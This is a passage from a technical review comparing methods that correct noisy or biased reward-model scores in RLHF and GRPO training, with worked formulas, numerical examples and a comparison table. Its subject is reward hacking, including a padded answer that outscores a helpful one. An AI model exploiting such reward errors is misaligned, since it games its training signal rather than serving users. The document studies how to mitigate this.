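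Sun and colleagues set the penalty to 10 times the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses. It is not obvious why this works, because the penalty does not use the standard deviation directly. If the recent responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a new response with the same distribution loses 10 points. One with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 loses only 1.4, so an unusually high score earns a smaller penalty as well as a higher reward. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, the response loses 5.2. The method therefore protects against a spurious high score only if the model also assigns it a large standard deviation. In the experiments, the overlap still worked better than the standard deviation.

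Banerjee and colleagues put the uncertainty into the KL penalty instead. They multiply each response's contribution to the penalty by the variance of its score, so the policy needs a stronger reason to move towards a response whose score is uncertain. Solving their objective directly gives

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp((score − ν) / (β · variance) − 1)

where ν is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to one. (The paper's version leaves out ν, which would make the policy depend on the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores.) If two responses have the same score and start out equally likely, but their variances are 1 and 4, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives the more reliable one 74% of the probability.

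They trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with the ordinary one for each of seven combinations of policy and reward. Only one combination used learned reward models. It trained GPT-2 on the average score of ten reward models and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The average true reward was not significantly different (0.34 with the weighted penalty, 0.31 with the ordinary one), but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. In the other six combinations, an AI judge gave a range of scores and training drew a reward at random from that range, so the error was simulated repeat noise. The average reward again stayed the same, while the share of policies worse than the starting model fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

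Part of this safety may come from staying closer to the starting model. If a judge's range is 30 points wide, the variance is 75, so the penalty on that response is 75 times as strong as in the ordinary runs. Comparing runs at equal divergence from the starting model would separate this effect from any other benefit of the correction.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, aim at GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their reward model predicts an interval for each score, and held-out ratings set its width. The method converts the width into a noise variance for each response, subtracts the average noise variance from the group's observed variance to estimate the signal variance, and computes

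advantage = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) · (score − group average) / √(signal variance)

The first factor is the shrinkage from regression calibration. In the earlier example of two prompts with equally noisy scores, this formula leaves noise of 0.28 and 0.30 if the noise variance is correct, compared with 0.29 and 0.95 under GRPO. To convert the interval to a noise variance, the paper divides the interval's full width, rather than half of it, by a normal quantile, which overstates the variance fourfold for normal errors.

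The formula helps less with a single outlier. Pan and colleagues describe a group of four responses in which a padded answer scores 20 and a helpful one scores 8. The group average is 9, so GRPO gives these two answers advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. If the error in the padded answer's score has a standard deviation of 10 and the errors in the other scores have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected advantages are 0.40 and −0.22. The correction removes most of the padded answer's influence, but training now discourages the helpful answer more because the outlier still counts fully in the group average.

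The experiments test only the reward model's predictions on three datasets, not the abstract's claim of less reward hacking. On the half of responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the model's predictions were more accurate than those of competing methods. It is still unknown whether the corrected advantages improve a policy.

Ono and colleagues need neither an ensemble nor labels. They focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether training makes a response more or less likely. Most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of internal features, so the smallest change in the weights that would flip the sign is

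radius = |advantage| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/radius, with ε chosen from the radii in the batch. A response with an advantage of 0.5 at a distance of 2 has a radius of 0.25. With ε = 0.5, its multiplier is −1, so training discourages a response that scored above average. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, the method had a higher win rate under a gold reward model than all the baselines, including an ensemble, in most settings.

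The method removes a smaller share of the advantage when it comes from a large, consistent flaw. If a padded response at the same distance has an advantage of 5, its radius is 2.5 and it keeps 80% of its advantage. The method detects scores that depend on the exact weights of the last layer, but not flaws in the features that those weights combine.

| Method | Error it addresses | What it needs | Reward in the experiments |
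|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and Li | repeat noise | error rates or repeated rewards | a few discrete values |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | random wrong verdicts | labelled answers | scores cut to 0 or 1 |
| Sun and colleagues | fixed error from inconsistent labels or unfamiliar responses | preference pairs | raw score |
| Banerjee and colleagues | repeat noise, and fixed error that differs between models | several models or a judge's range | raw score |
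| Pan and colleagues | fixed error like that in the held-out data | held-out ratings | raw score, no policy trained |
| Ono and colleagues | fixed error from the last layer | the reward model's weights | raw score |

### Correcting before or after the transform

None of these studies combined its correction with a smooth curve such as the log-sigmoid. A developer who wants to use both has to decide which to apply first, and the order can matter more than the correction itself.

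Suppose a response scores two points above the reference, the error has a fixed standard deviation of s = 0.5, and β = 0.5. The penalty that cancels the effect of the noise on the raw score is s²/(2β) = 0.25 points. The table shows what happens if the developer applies the same penalty to the log-sigmoid, whose slope at this score is 0.119. The last column gives the drop in score that would have the same effect.

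| Order | Reward | Equivalent drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.127 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.25, then transform | −0.160 | 0.25 |
| Transform, then subtract 0.25 | −0.377 | 1.22 |
| Transform, then subtract 0.25 × slope | −0.157 | 0.23 |

Without the rescaling, the penalty is almost five times too large. The mistake would be easy to miss in a test on poor responses, because the slope is close to 1 four points below the reference. There, subtracting 0.25 after the transform has the same effect as lowering the reward by 0.25 points before it.

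Rescaling by the slope preserves the size of the raw penalty, but that size may no longer be right after the transform. Under the log-sigmoid, the noise-pull formula implies that fixed errors make the poor response look 0.24 points better than it is, so the raw penalty is about right for that response. They make the good response look 0.08 points worse than it is, so any penalty on it adds to a bias the transform has introduced.

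The signal variance of Pan and colleagues needs a different adjustment, because variance scales with the square of the transformation's slope. For the response at two points, the noise variance falls from 0.25 on the raw score to about 0.004 after the log-sigmoid. If a group's true scores have a standard deviation of one point around that level, the observed variance of the transformed rewards is about 0.05. Subtracting the original 0.25 would make the estimated signal variance negative, even though most of the observed variance comes from differences in the true scores.

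When rewards are pass or fail verdicts, the threshold is the transform. El Mansouri and colleagues apply the threshold before measuring error rates, so the measured rates apply to the reward used in training. A developer who changes the threshold has to measure them again. When a model is trained on the logarithm of a success rate, the developer has to correct the rate before taking the logarithm, because false positives flatten the curve at low success rates, where it should be steepest.
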